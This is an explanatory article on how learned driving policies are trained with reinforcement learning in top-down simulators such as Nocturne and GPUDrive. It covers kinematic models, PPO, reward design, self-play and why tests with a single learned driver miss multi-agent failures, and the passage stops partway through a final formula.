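# Multi-agent failure modes in simple learned driving policies

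## What is a learned driving policy, and what does a two-dimensional road contain?

A driving policy is a function that turns what a car observes at a given moment into a steering angle and an acceleration. In a learned policy, the function is a neural network, and nobody programs the rules of driving into it. A training program has the network drive simulated cars, scores the results with a numerical reward, and adjusts the network so that actions that led to higher rewards become more likely. This method, reinforcement learning, needs far more driving than anyone could safely collect on real roads, as Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) note in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. Researchers therefore run it in simulators, many of which represent the road as a flat plan seen from above.

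A learned driver is a simulated car controlled by a trained policy. It may drive well among cars that follow a recording or a fixed formula, but crash or stall when the same policy controls several cars at once or when it meets policies from other training runs. These failures come from how the cars' decisions combine, which is easier to understand after a description of what the simulated road contains and how much each car can know about it.

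### Lines, rectangles and time steps

The map consists of polylines, which are chains of points joined by straight segments. Some mark lane centres or painted lines, and others mark road edges, which a vehicle must not cross. *Nocturne* (Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulator of that name whose scenes hold on average about 30 vehicles and 4,800 road-edge points. Each car is a rectangle with a position, a heading and a speed. A car has collided if its rectangle overlaps another car's or crosses a road edge.

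Time advances in steps, usually 0.1 seconds long. At every step the simulator computes an observation for each learned driver, the policy returns an action, and the simulator moves all the cars and checks for collisions.

The observation is a list of numbers. In Nocturne it contains 6,727 numbers, covering the nearest 16 vehicles, 500 road points and 4 stop signs. For each vehicle it gives the speed, size, heading, type and relative position. It omits other cars' destinations, which the benchmark's rules let designers share among the cars during training but not at test time. A learned driver therefore has to infer from another car's movement whether that car is about to turn across its path. Nocturne also limits the view to a cone 120 degrees wide and 80 metres deep, and vehicles block the view of whatever is behind them. The policy can turn the simulated driver's head to look elsewhere.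 Sisask and colleagues, who trained their policies on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu, supplied the nearest 63 objects and 200 road elements within 100 metres, with no blocked views.

An action is a choice of acceleration and steering. In the Tartu work, the policy picks one of 7 accelerations, from −4 to 4 m/s², and one of 13 steering angles, from −38 to 38 degrees, so it has 91 possible actions at each step. The policy networks are small, with around 600,000 parameters each.

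The reward can be very simple. *GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues, 2024) gives a car 1 for coming within a set distance of its goal and 0 otherwise. The goal is the last recorded position of the real vehicle that the simulated car replaces. An episode is one run of a scene. In GPUDrive, it ends for a car when the car reaches its goal or collides, and the simulator then removes the car. Nocturne adds a time limit of 80 steps, or 8 seconds, because otherwise a car could solve every scene by creeping forwards. The limit means that a car that waits for another has less time left to reach its own goal.

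### How a car moves in one step

Most of these simulators compute motion with a kinematic bicycle model. It merges the two front wheels into one steerable wheel and the two rear wheels into one fixed wheel, and it assumes that neither slides sideways. Let (x, y) be the position, θ the heading, v the speed, δ the steering angle, a the acceleration, L the wheelbase (the distance between the axles) and Δt the time step. In its simplest form the model is:

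```
x  ←  x + v · cos θ · Δt
y  ←  y + v · sin θ · Δt
θ  ←  θ + (v / L) · tan δ · Δt
v  ←  v + a · Δt
```

Suppose a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres is travelling at 10 m/s with its front wheel turned 5 degrees. The tangent of 5 degrees is 0.0875, so the heading changes at (10 / 2.8) × 0.0875 = 0.312 radians per second. In one 0.1-second step, the car advances one metre and its heading turns 0.031 radians, or about 1.8 degrees. If the policy holds the same steering for ten steps, the car moves 9.9 metres forward and 1.4 metres to the side, and its heading turns 18 degrees.

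Nocturne and GPUDrive use a slightly more detailed version that tracks the car's centre of gravity, which moves at a small angle to the heading (2.5 degrees in this example). The correction changes the turn per step by about 0.1%.

The model's larger weakness is its lack of friction. The car in the example follows a circle of 32 metres' radius and needs a sideways acceleration of 3.1 m/s² to stay on it. At 20 m/s the same steering angle requires 12.5 m/s², more than the acceleration of gravity, yet the car still follows the circle in the model. In early experiments by Sisask and colleagues, cars took sharp curves at impossible speeds for this reason. They then capped each car's acceleration at a randomly drawn friction limit between 0.7 and 1.3 times gravity, so a car that enters a bend too fast now runs wide.

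### Recorded and scripted traffic

The other cars on the road have to move somehow, and there are two usual ways of moving them without training anything.

Log replay moves the other vehicles along recorded human trajectories. Nocturne and GPUDrive take these trajectories from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of short traffic scenes that sensor-equipped cars recorded on real streets. Nocturne uses nine-second snippets with ten positions per second. A replayed car does not react to other traffic and passes through each recorded position on schedule, whatever the learned driver in front of it does. The recordings also have gaps, because the sensing car could log only the vehicles in its view. Vinitsky and colleagues found vehicles that appear and disappear, and goals that require a car to stop in the middle of a highway, probably behind a queue that the sensors missed. They kept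 only vehicles present at the first step.

A scripted driver follows a fixed formula instead. The usual formula is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000) published in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. The IDM sets a car's acceleration from its speed v, the bumper-to-bumper gap s to the car ahead, and the closing speed Δv between the two cars.

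```
acceleration  =  A · [ 1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / s)² ]

s*  =  s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2 · √(A·b))
```

A car at rest on an empty road accelerates at its maximum A, because the other terms in the bracket are zero and only the 1 remains. Treiber and colleagues set A to 0.73 m/s². The term (v / v₀)⁴ reduces the acceleration as the car nears its desired speed v₀, 120 km/h in their freeway simulations, and brings it to zero at v₀. The last term makes the car brake, and grows with the square of s*/s, the ratio of the desired gap to the actual gap.

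The desired gap has three parts. The first, s₀, is the 2 metres that drivers keep when standing in a queue. The second, v·T, is the distance the car covers in a safe following time T of 1.6 seconds. The third depends on the closing speed and on a comfortable braking rate b of 1.67 m/s², and it makes the car brake early for slower or standing traffic. Suppose a scripted car drives at 10 m/s, 20 metres behind another. If the car ahead is also doing 10 m/s, the desired gap is 18 metres and the follower speeds up slightly, at 0.13 m/s². If the car ahead is standing still, the desired gap is 63 metres and the follower brakes at 6.6 m/s².

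This braking keeps the model free of collisions in the single-lane traffic it was designed for. But the formula includes only one other vehicle, the one in front, and has no steering and no rule for who should go first at a crossing. Simulators built on recordings often add a rule of this sort to a recorded path. Kazemkhani and colleagues describe a car that follows its logged trajectory and slows down if something passes in front of it, so it can react to other road users but cannot swerve or negotiate with them.

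Both kinds of traffic remain in use. *CounterPlay* (2026) cites a recent method that fine-tunes a driving policy against log-replayed cars. *DriveZero* (2026) tests a mixture in which the policy controls up to ten vehicles besides the main one while the IDM drives four more. The alternative to both is self-play, which trains a policy in traffic made up of copies of itself. *SHRED* (2026) uses self-play without any replayed trajectories, and trains cars, pedestrians and cyclists together, each with their own way of moving.

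### From one agent to many

The standard mathematical description of a one-agent learning problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a transition rule

```
P(next state | state, action)
```

which gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. Solving the problem means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. If the car observes only part of the state, as in Nocturne's view cone, the process is partially observable, and a policy may need memory to do well.

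A single learned driver in replayed or scripted traffic fits this description. The other cars' behaviour is fixed in advance, so it is part of the transition rule and belongs to the environment, as the road edges do.

With several learned drivers the description becomes a partially observable stochastic game, which is how Vinitsky and colleagues set up Nocturne. Every agent has its own observations, actions and rewards, and the next state depends on what all of them do:

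```
P(next state | state, action₁, action₂, …, actionₙ)
```

To predict the result of its own action, car 1 has to average this rule over the actions of cars 2 to n, weighting each combination by its probability under their policies. The other cars' policies are therefore part of car 1's environment, so the environment changes when those policies do, even if the map and physics stay the same. In self-play this happens throughout training. *CounterPlay* points out that when one policy controls every car, the distribution of situations it trains on changes along with its behaviour.

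We can therefore define a "best policy" only for a given set of other drivers. Nosing into a junction works when other cars give way but causes a crash when they nose in too. A test score depends on both the policy and the traffic it was tested in, so it may not hold with different drivers.

### What the main simulators model

highway-env (2018) and SMARTS (2020) are older two-dimensional environments. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tactics2D*, group them as bird's-eye-view libraries with no planned link to simulators that have richer sensors or physics engines. In the comparison that Vinitsky and colleagues drew up in 2022, highway-env supplies models of human drivers but does not support several learned drivers at once, whereas SMARTS does both. The same comparison lists DeepDrive-Zero (2020) as supporting several learned drivers with neither recorded trajectories nor human-driver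 models to put beside them.

Nocturne introduced real maps and recordings together with the blocked view. GPUDrive moved a similar design onto graphics processors and lets the user choose among three kinds of observation: everything within a radius, a simulated laser scan in all directions, or a human-like cone. Its 2024 version did not properly represent lanes, which makes a reward such as "stay in the middle of the lane" hard to define. PufferDrive is a rebuilt and faster GPUDrive. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports training speeds of 2,000 steps per second for Nocturne, 50,000 for GPUDrive and 320,000 for PufferDrive. Reinforcement learning needs billions of steps, so speed of this order determines which experiments a university group can run. That version of PufferDrive still lacked traffic lights and could not represent overpasses. The Tartu researchers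 built on PufferDrive and added lights, as coloured stop lines, and pedestrians who walk along fixed paths.

None of these set-ups includes camera images, and most have no detection errors. Sisask and colleagues call their assumption of perfect observation a fundamental limitation, since walls can hide real objects and real detectors make mistakes. Tyre behaviour is crude even with a friction cap. Drivers' signals are missing too. Nocturne's vehicle features, for example, include no turn signal, horn, flashed headlight or wave of the hand, so a car can communicate only by how it moves.

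These omissions are partly an advantage for studying interaction. If two simulated cars collide even though each had the other's exact position and speed, the fault must lie in their decisions rather than in a sensor. But people use some of the missing signals to settle who goes first, so failure rates from a simulator without them are weak evidence of how often the same failures would occur on a street.

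### Miscoordination and conflict

A multi-agent failure mode is a recurring failure that depends on the interaction of several agents and would not arise in essentially the same way with one. For example, two learned drivers might reach a crossing together, stop for each other and never move again. Neither has made a mistake that one could identify without looking at the other. Many crashes in these simulators are not multi-agent failures. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 56 failed test runs and found that in 18 per cent of them the car had driven too close to the road edge and hit it, which it could have done on an empty road.

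Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide failures of cooperation by whether the agents share the same objectives. Miscoordination occurs when agents share an objective but choose incompatible actions. For instance, driving on the left and driving on the right both work, but mixing the two endangers everyone. They define conflict broadly as any outcome among agents with partly different objectives that falls short of the Pareto frontier, meaning that at least one agent could have done better without another doing worse.

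Coordination failures and conflicts call for different remedies. Hammond and colleagues argue that agents with the same preferences can coordinate easily if they can communicate. One agent announces what it will do and the others adapt, since the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate. Announcements help much less in a conflict, where an agent may gain by bluffing or by ignoring what it has heard.

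Cooperation failures in driving can be classed as either conflict or miscoordination. Vinitsky and colleagues describe Nocturne as mixed-motive because each simulated car earns a reward for reaching its own goal. On a strict reading, every such failure in it would therefore be a conflict. Hammond and colleagues take a more practical view of two autonomous vehicles on the same road. A collision would harm both vehicles far more than a risky overtaking manoeuvre could benefit either, so they treat the vehicles' goals as nearly identical and a crash between them as miscoordination.

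That reasoning depends on the rewards, which the designer sets. The Tartu training assigns each car a random collision penalty, from zero upwards, to vary the traffic. A car with a penalty near zero loses little directly in a crash. When it hits a cautious car at a junction, a shared signal about who should go first would probably not have prevented the collision.

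## How is a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning?

The network's parameters are random at the start of training, so it drives randomly. The training program then repeats a cycle thousands of times. In each cycle, it collects data from the network's driving, adjusts the parameters to improve that driving, and discards the data. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Experiments in Nocturne, GPUDrive and PufferDrive all use PPO or a close variant.

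### One training cycle

*Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes a training cycle that collects driving data, estimates the advantage of each action, then updates the policy and a second function that predicts rewards. In *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026) ran 800 scenes in parallel in GPUDrive and updated the policy after every 524,288 steps driven by the cars combined. They divided those steps into batches of 16,384 and used each batch twice, so each cycle made 64 small adjustments to the network. A full run of two billion steps contained about 3,800 cycles.

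The advantage of an action measures how much better it turned out than the policy's usual behaviour in the same situation. To estimate it, the program needs a prediction of what the car would normally have earned. The value function V supplies this prediction. It estimates the total reward still to come, with each later step counting for slightly less, by a discount factor γ that is usually 0.99. After every step the program computes an error:

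```
δ  =  reward + γ · V(next observation) − V(present observation)
```

Suppose the predicted value is 0.70 as a car approaches a junction. The car accelerates and receives no reward, and the prediction rises to 0.75. The error is 0.99 × 0.75 − 0.70, or about +0.04, so the step went slightly better than expected. If the car instead collides, receives a reward of −1 and has no future reward, the error is −1 − 0.70, or −1.70.

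The advantage of an action adds up this error and the ones that follow it, with shrinking weights:

```
advantage  =  δ₀ + (γλ) · δ₁ + (γλ)² · δ₂ + …
```

With the common setting λ = 0.95, each weight is 0.94 times the one before. A collision therefore counts at 54% of its size for the action taken one second earlier, and at 16% for the action taken three seconds earlier. But a driver who enters a junction too fast has often made the decisive mistake several seconds before the impact. The policy is penalized for that mistake mostly indirectly, over many cycles, as the value function learns to predict lower returns for cars that approach at such speeds.

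This calculation does not identify who caused a collision. If the reward is −1 for any contact and a car hits a waiting car from behind, the waiting car's recent actions also receive a negative advantage.

### The clipped objective

Once the advantages are known, the program could simply raise the probability of every action with a positive one. But the advantages describe driving by the old policy, and a large change would leave the new policy in situations that the data do not cover. PPO therefore compares the new probability of each action with the old one:

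```
r  =  new probability of the action / old probability of the action

objective  =  average of  min( r · A,  clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )
```

A is the advantage. The clip function replaces any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε and any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε. Koprulu and colleagues set ε to 0.2, as did earlier driving studies, so the clipped ratio lies between 0.8 and 1.2.

If an action has advantage 2 and its probability has risen by half, then r = 1.5. The unclipped product is 1.5 × 2 = 3 and the clipped product is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, so the term takes the smaller value, 2.4. Raising the probability further would leave the term at 2.4, so this action does not lead the program to raise it.

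| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped product | Clipped product | Term used | Does a further change in the same direction improve the term? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 | No |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 | No, it makes it worse |
| −2 | 0.5 | −1 | −1.6 | −1.6 | No |
| −2 | 1.5 | −3 | −2.4 | −3 | No, it makes it worse |

In the rows with r = 0.5 for a good action and r = 1.5 for a bad one, the network has moved the wrong way. The minimum in these rows is the unclipped product, so clipping does not weaken the correction.

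The clipped version of the algorithm removes the incentive to move the policy far, but sets no hard limit on how far it can move (OpenAI, *Proximal Policy Optimization*). Liu (2026) lists reasons why the ratios still tend to stay moderate in practice: every update starts from a ratio of 1, the advantages are noisy, and one network produces all the probabilities, so changing the probability of one action also changes others.

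### What the reward pays for

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) use a sparse reward in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. A car receives +1 for coming within 2 metres of its goal, −1 for colliding or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. This leaves much of the car's behaviour unspecified, and they point out that a policy trained on this reward alone may learn to arrive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

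A sparse reward also gives a beginner little to go on, because cars that drive at random seldom reach a goal. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore added a dense reward in Nocturne, which a car receives at every step:

```
reward  =  0.2 · (1 − d / d₀)  +  0.2 · (1 − |v − v_goal| / 40)  +  0.2 · (1 − φ / 2π)
```

Here d is the distance to the goal, d₀ is that distance at the start, v is the car's speed, v_goal is the target arrival speed, and φ is the angle between the car's heading and the target heading. A car that is halfway to its goal, 4 m/s off the target speed and pointing in the right direction earns 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for distance, 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for speed and 0.20 for heading, for a total of 0.48 per step.

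This per-step reward gives cars a reason to loiter. A car can earn at most 0.6 per step, and an episode lasts 80 steps, so a car that hovered just outside its goal could earn up to 48. When a car arrives, the simulator removes it and the per-step reward stops. If the bonus for arriving were 30, a car that could arrive with 60 steps left would do better to stop short, since 60 × 0.6 is 36. Vinitsky and colleagues set the bonus to 80, which is more than a car could earn by loitering for the whole episode.

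The bonus makes a car arrive promptly only if future rewards are discounted. Without discounting, the car could loiter until the last step and still collect the bonus. With γ = 0.99, postponing a reward of 80 by one step reduces its value by 0.8, while the extra step earns at most 0.6. A bonus below 60 could still leave the car better off waiting, even if it exceeded 48.

The dense formula has no term for collisions. The simulator removes a car that crashes, so the car loses whatever reward it would have earned afterwards. The size of this loss depends on the situation. A car with five steps left and no safe way of reaching its goal loses at most 3 points by crashing, so a reckless manoeuvre with a 4% chance of earning the 80 points, or 3.2 points on average, is worth attempting.

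Discounting sparse rewards also creates time pressure. Suppose a car can pull out now, with probability p of a crash that stops it reaching the goal, or wait two seconds and go safely. The reward for the goal is 1, the penalty for a crash is 1, and the discount is 0.99 per step, with ten steps a second. Pulling out is then worth (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, and waiting is worth 0.99²⁰, or 0.82. The policy with the highest expected reward pulls out whenever the crash risk is below about 9%. If cars can drive on after a collision and still reach the goal, as in the set-up that Koprulu and colleagues use, the same penalty gives a threshold of 18%.

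Measurements by Cornelisse and colleagues fit this arithmetic. Their self-play policies finished an episode in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for versions anchored to a little human driving data. The unanchored policies differed from the recorded human drivers by 2.4 metres sideways but by 13.3 metres along the road, mostly because they drove so fast.

Dense rewards have their own side effects because they reward progress along a path that the designer has guessed. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their dense reward changes which policy is optimal. Extra information in the goal can still help. When they removed the target speed from the goal, the goal rate (the share of vehicles that reached their goals) fell from 71.7% to 64.9%, even though the goals were easier to satisfy. The collision rate (the share that hit another vehicle or a road edge) rose from 20.3% to 29.3%. They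 suggest that the target speed had given the vehicles a hint about how to drive the scene.

### One learned driver, or the same network in every car

The reward and the update rule are the same whether the program trains one car or fifty. What differs is who drives the others.

In single-driver training, one learned driver moves among scripted or replayed cars, and the program uses only the learned driver's experience. The fixed behaviour of the other cars makes learning easier, but the policy can come to rely on their habits. Tang (2020), in *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play*, gives the example of scripted cars that tend to brake suddenly and always yield to a merging vehicle. A policy trained among them learns to be extremely aggressive, which is dangerous among drivers who do not always yield.

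In self-play, one network drives many cars, each from its own observation. The cars exchange no messages, and each earns its own reward. Koprulu and colleagues let the network control up to 64 cars in a scene. In Nocturne's baseline, the shared policy controls up to 20 cars and the rest replay recorded trajectories.

Sharing a network saves memory and produces data quickly. A Nocturne scene has about 8.5 controllable cars on average, so each simulated moment yields about that many samples of experience instead of one. The actions of both cars in every encounter, such as one pulling out and the other braking for it, also enter the same batch and adjust the same parameters.

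Cornelisse and colleagues compared the two kinds of training. They counted a collision as at-fault if the other vehicle was in front of the controlled car and the controlled car was moving towards it. Policies trained against replayed cars had at-fault collision rates of 0.2–0.3% in replayed traffic. The rates were still low but about four times higher, at 0.8–1.2%, when copies of the same policy drove all the cars.

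### Traffic that changes with the policy

In self-play, coordination is easy at first because most cars fail before they can get in each other's way. Two cars that hit the kerb after ten metres never meet at the junction beyond it. Once the policy can follow a road, the cars reach the junction together and one has to give way. The traffic therefore gets harder as the policy improves, so a designer doesn't have to prepare a series of harder exercises.

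Koprulu and colleagues describe how policy updates keep creating new conflicts between cars late into training. An update that helps some cars in a scene also changes their paths, which can put them in conflict with others, and dense scenes have more cars that affect each other this way. They scored scenes by how much the policy could still learn from them, and found that large policy updates soon made the scores out of date. Their explanation is plausible, but all their training runs used self-play, so they could not separate the effect of changing traffic from the effect of the policy's own learning.

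PPO's advantage estimates use recent driving to predict which actions will increase reward, which assumes that the environment stays the same. This assumption fails in self-play because the environment changes with every policy update, a problem known as non-stationarity.

Suppose cars at a junction give way to a car nosing in nine times in ten, and the cars crash otherwise. Under the sparse reward, nosing in earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. If waiting earns 0.7, nosing in has the higher advantage, and the update makes it more likely. The same update applies to the cars on the other road, so they give way less often. Once they do so only seven times in ten, nosing in earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is less than waiting earns. The original estimate was correct for the traffic in which the program collected its data, but the cars no longer behave that way.

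When one network drives every car, PPO's clipping limits changes in the traffic as well as in the policy, a benefit that single-driver training does not need. The limit applies only within a cycle, so changes can still build up over many cycles. If a car noses in 10% of the time and that share grows by a factor of 1.2 each cycle, it reaches 62% after ten cycles. A run of the size that Koprulu and colleagues used has 3,800 cycles.

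Self-play can produce competent driving policies despite non-stationarity. In the 2026 experiments by Cornelisse and colleagues, after plain self-play without human data, 1.0% of cars collided with another vehicle when copies of the policy drove all of them. Training had settled on behaviour that worked among copies, but this result does not show whether it would work with other drivers.

### Tang's staged self-play

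Tang's 2020 study at Apple was an early attempt to get the benefits of self-play while keeping part of the traffic fixed. The task was a "zipper merge", where cars enter a short stretch of road in different lanes and many need to cross to the other side before it ends. Tang traced the road from a satellite image and gave each car a random destination. Up to about ten other cars took part. The policy controlled steering, acceleration and the turn signal. Its inputs were a top-down image of the scene and measurements of the eight nearest vehicles.

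The reward was +100 for reaching the destination, −500 for a collision and −250 for leaving the road. Smaller terms rewarded speed and penalised jerky steering, driving off-centre and keeping the signal on. A policy that crashes constantly might learn only to avoid moving, so Tang started the collision and off-road penalties at −100 and raised them to their full size over the first 1,000 updates.

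Training had three stages. In the first, the policy learned among only scripted cars, which followed a version of the IDM with added lane-changing rules. In the second, 30% of the cars were scripted, 30% used the finished first-stage policy and 40% used the policy still in training. In the third, 10% were scripted, 20% used the first-stage policy, 30% used the second-stage policy and 40% used the policy in training. More than half of the traffic therefore stayed fixed while the policy changed. Performance dipped when each stage introduced a new mixture of cars, then recovered.

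Tang tested each policy in 250 trials. The table gives the share of trials in which the tested car reached its destination and, in brackets, the share that ended in a collision.

| Policy under test | Scripted traffic only | Half scripted, half first-stage policy | Final training mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted driver | 62.8% (0.8%) | – | – |
| After stage 1 | 94.8% (4.0%) | 77.2% (12.4%) | – |
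| After stage 2 | 96.0% (3.6%) | 91.2% (4.4%) | – |
| After stage 3 | 93.2% (6.0%) | 94.8% (4.8%) | 98.2% (1.4%) |

The headline rise in successful merges, from 63% to 98%, compares scripted drivers among other scripted drivers with the final policy in the traffic mixture it had trained with, so the traffic differs as well as the driver. The middle column is a fairer measure of what self-play added, because all three learned policies face the same traffic. There the success rate rose from 77.2% to 94.8%, and collisions fell from 12.4% to 4.8%.

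The scripted drivers seldom crashed. They failed mostly because their simple rule for accepting a gap kept them from reaching the right lane. The final policy solved that problem but was not measurably safer than they were, since collision rates of 0.8% and 1.4% are too close to distinguish with 250 trials each. In purely scripted traffic, it did no better than the first-stage policy.

In most of the remaining collisions, the car in front stopped abruptly and the learned driver braked too late. In one case the learned driver stopped in time, but the car behind ran into it. Tang suggested that other drivers' hidden intentions, the coarse time step and a poorly scaled reward might be causes, but did not test them separately.

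### How speed changed what could be trained

Tang's policies learned from about ten million steps, or 278 hours of driving. Later training runs were hundreds or thousands of times longer. The rates in the last column are calculated from the number of steps and the duration.

| Study and simulator | Steps in one run | Duration | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinitsky and colleagues, Nocturne (2022) | 3 billion | about 2 days | 17,000 |
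| Koprulu and colleagues, GPUDrive (2026) | 2 billion | about 60 hours | 9,300 |
| Cornelisse and colleagues, PufferDrive (2026) | 20 billion | 15 hours | 370,000 |

These rates differ from the ones usually quoted. Nocturne's published speed is just over 2,000 steps per second, but the training run used ten processor cores, so this lower figure probably describes a single simulator process. Kazemkhani and colleagues advertised GPUDrive at a million frames per second, which is the speed of the simulation alone. According to the PufferDrive 2.0 release notes by Cornelisse and colleagues, training in GPUDrive reached only 30,000 to 50,000 steps per second because of how it arranged memory and grouped data. These differences matter when interpreting claims of a several-hundredfold acceleration.

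Training has still become much faster. According to the release notes, the time needed for 80% of cars to reach their goals fell from about 48 hours in Nocturne to 1.7 hours in GPUDrive and 4 minutes in PufferDrive. This measure reflects better algorithms as well as faster simulation. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues report that current simulators run at 300,000 to 20 million steps per second on one consumer graphics card. Gigaflow, a larger self-play system, covered 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving in ten days.

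Fast simulation made the sparse reward practical. Random driving rarely succeeds, but a few successes in every thousand attempts are enough when a run contains billions of steps. Fast simulation also lets researchers train on more varied scenes. An earlier self-play study in Nocturne took five days to collect 140 million steps in 200 scenes, while the 2026 PufferDrive experiments used up to 50,000 scenes. Cornelisse and colleagues found that self-play policies trained on ten scenes collided in 25% of unfamiliar scenes with replayed traffic, compared with about 2% for those trained on 50,000.

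More training steps help less when cars have to coordinate. Cornelisse and colleagues selected the 200 test scenes in which the controlled car's recorded path crossed those of other vehicles most often. In these scenes, with replayed traffic, plain self-play had an at-fault collision rate of 4.9%, compared with 2.1% in ordinary scenes. They think the training scenes are partly responsible. Each lasts nine seconds and contains few close interactions, so even 63 years of simulated driving includes relatively little practice at situations where two cars are heading for the same piece of road.

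## What does a test with one learned driver miss?

The results quoted so far come from different tests. Some studies count the cars that crash, while others count the scenes that contain a crash. Some surround the tested car with recorded traffic, while others surround it with copies of itself. These choices determine whether the results can show a failure between two learned drivers.

### What counts as a failure

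Cornelisse and colleagues check each controlled car in each run against the definitions below and report the share of cars that meet them.

| Measure | A controlled car counts if it … |
|---|---|
| Goal rate | comes within 2 metres of its destination in time, even if it hit something on the way |
| Collision rate | touches another vehicle at least once |
| At-fault collision rate | touches a vehicle that is in front of it while moving towards that vehicle |
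| Off-road rate | crosses a road edge |
| Combined score | reaches its destination without touching another vehicle or leaving the road |

Other studies define the same terms differently. Nocturne's collision rates, for example, include failures that the table lists as off-road. A collision rate also needs a goal rate or a combined score beside it, because a car that never starts moving rarely hits anything. None of these measures distinguishes a slow scrape from a high-speed crash. To make that distinction, Cornelisse and colleagues estimate how much the impact changes the car's speed. For two cars of equal weight, their formula gives 0.55 times the speed at which the cars were approaching each other.

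The at-fault rule depends only on geometry. Suppose a learned driver pulls out of a side road and a car on the main road hits its door. The learned driver is not counted at fault, because the other car was beside it rather than in front. If the other car was replayed, the crash doesn't count toward any driver's at-fault rate. The rule can also be too harsh because, as Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge, some replayed cars cut into the tested car's lane so abruptly that no braking could have prevented contact. In their 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, the policy from plain self-play touched another vehicle in 8.7% of runs among replayed cars and was counted at fault in 4.9%. The remaining 3.8 points include cars that ran into it from behind, and may include some of its own reckless pull-outs.

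Collision rates per car and per scene can differ widely. Suppose 100 scenes contain ten learned drivers each, and ten of the scenes have one crash between two cars. Twenty of the 1,000 cars have crashed, so the collision rate is 2% per car and 10% per scene. The rate per scene rises with more cars in each scene, even if no car drives worse.

### What each kind of traffic can reveal

Cornelisse and colleagues test each policy three times: among replayed cars, among scripted cars, and with copies of the policy in every car.

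Replayed cars can cause crashes that a human driver would have avoided. If the tested car slows down where the original driver did not, the replayed car behind it keeps following its recorded motion and runs into it. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) measured this by having a test car depart from its recorded behaviour. Log replay produced many collisions, while learned traffic models that could react produced far fewer.

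Replay can also make a policy look safer than it is, because the recorded drivers had already adjusted to the human whose place the tested car takes. If that human went first at a junction and the others braked, they brake again in every replay. A policy that enters at the same moment will have a gap whether or not it would have checked for one.

Scripted cars react only in the ways their formula allows. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the IDM cars of a widely used benchmark with learned ones. At one junction, the IDM car always forced its way through, while the learned car gave way as a human would. Changing the traffic also reversed a ranking. On a random selection of scenes with IDM traffic, a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed scored 91.6 and the recorded human path scored 75.9. With learned traffic, the planner scored 90.6 and the human path 94.3. Because real human driving scored so poorly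 with IDM traffic, that test probably measures how well a driver suits IDM cars.

Traffic is not always easier for the tested car when other cars react to it. *REINS* (2026) tested two planners on recorded highway scenes, then switched recorded cars within 50 metres of the tested car to the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) once an interaction began. Collision rates rose from 6.1% to 6.9% for one planner and from 12.8% to 15.4% for the other.

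A test with one learned driver misses encounters between learned drivers. If one car in a group of 20 has a learned driver, 19 pairs of cars include it, but none has two learned drivers. If all 20 cars have learned drivers, there are 190 such pairs, although most of them never come near each other.

Some recent studies also test what happens when the policy controls every vehicle or vessel. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) does this in its main test, where the policy controls all 32 road users on 10,000 unfamiliar maps. A separate test, with one controlled car in replayed traffic, measures how well the policy transfers to other datasets. *JaxNaviSim* (2026), a simulator for ships, runs the same stretches of water once with the policy controlling one vessel and once with it controlling all of them. The runs with one vessel show how much of any failure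 comes from the policy alone. Under every training method tested, the ships reached sharper turns and larger accelerations when the policy controlled all of them.

A policy may do well among copies of itself only because they behave the same way. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) therefore also tests policies from separate training runs together, a method called cross-play.

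### The situations depend on the other drivers

A policy can pass a test with one learned driver and fail with several because it meets different situations. One can write this down with the state-occupancy distribution, which Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018) use in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation*:

```
ρ(s)  =  (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · P(car is in situation s at step t)
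```

Here ρ(s) is the share of the car's driving spent in situation s. Early steps count slightly more because of the discount factor γ, and the factor in front makes the shares add up to 1.

The probability on the right depends on everyone on the road. Let ρ₁ be the distribution when the policy drives one car among recorded or scripted ones, and ρₙ the distribution when it drives all n cars. Let e(s) be the chance that the policy makes a mistake in situation s. The average error in each test is then:

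```
error₁  =  Σ ρ₁(s) · e(s)
errorₙ  =  Σ ρₙ(s) · e(s)
```

Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of a mistake in ordinary traffic and a 50% chance when another car stops halfway across a junction. Human drivers seldom stop there, so among replayed cars this situation makes up 0.1% of the driving. The average error is 0.999 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.5, or 0.15%. Copies of the policy hesitate more often, so among them the situation makes up 5%. The same policy's average error is then 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.6%, which is about 17 times higher.

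A small error₁ puts no useful limit on errorₙ. Training reduces e(s) only in situations that come up, because a mistake in a situation the car never meets costs it nothing. Where ρ₁(s) is zero, e(s) could be anything up to 1. The most one can say in general is

```
errorₙ  ≤  error₁ + D
```

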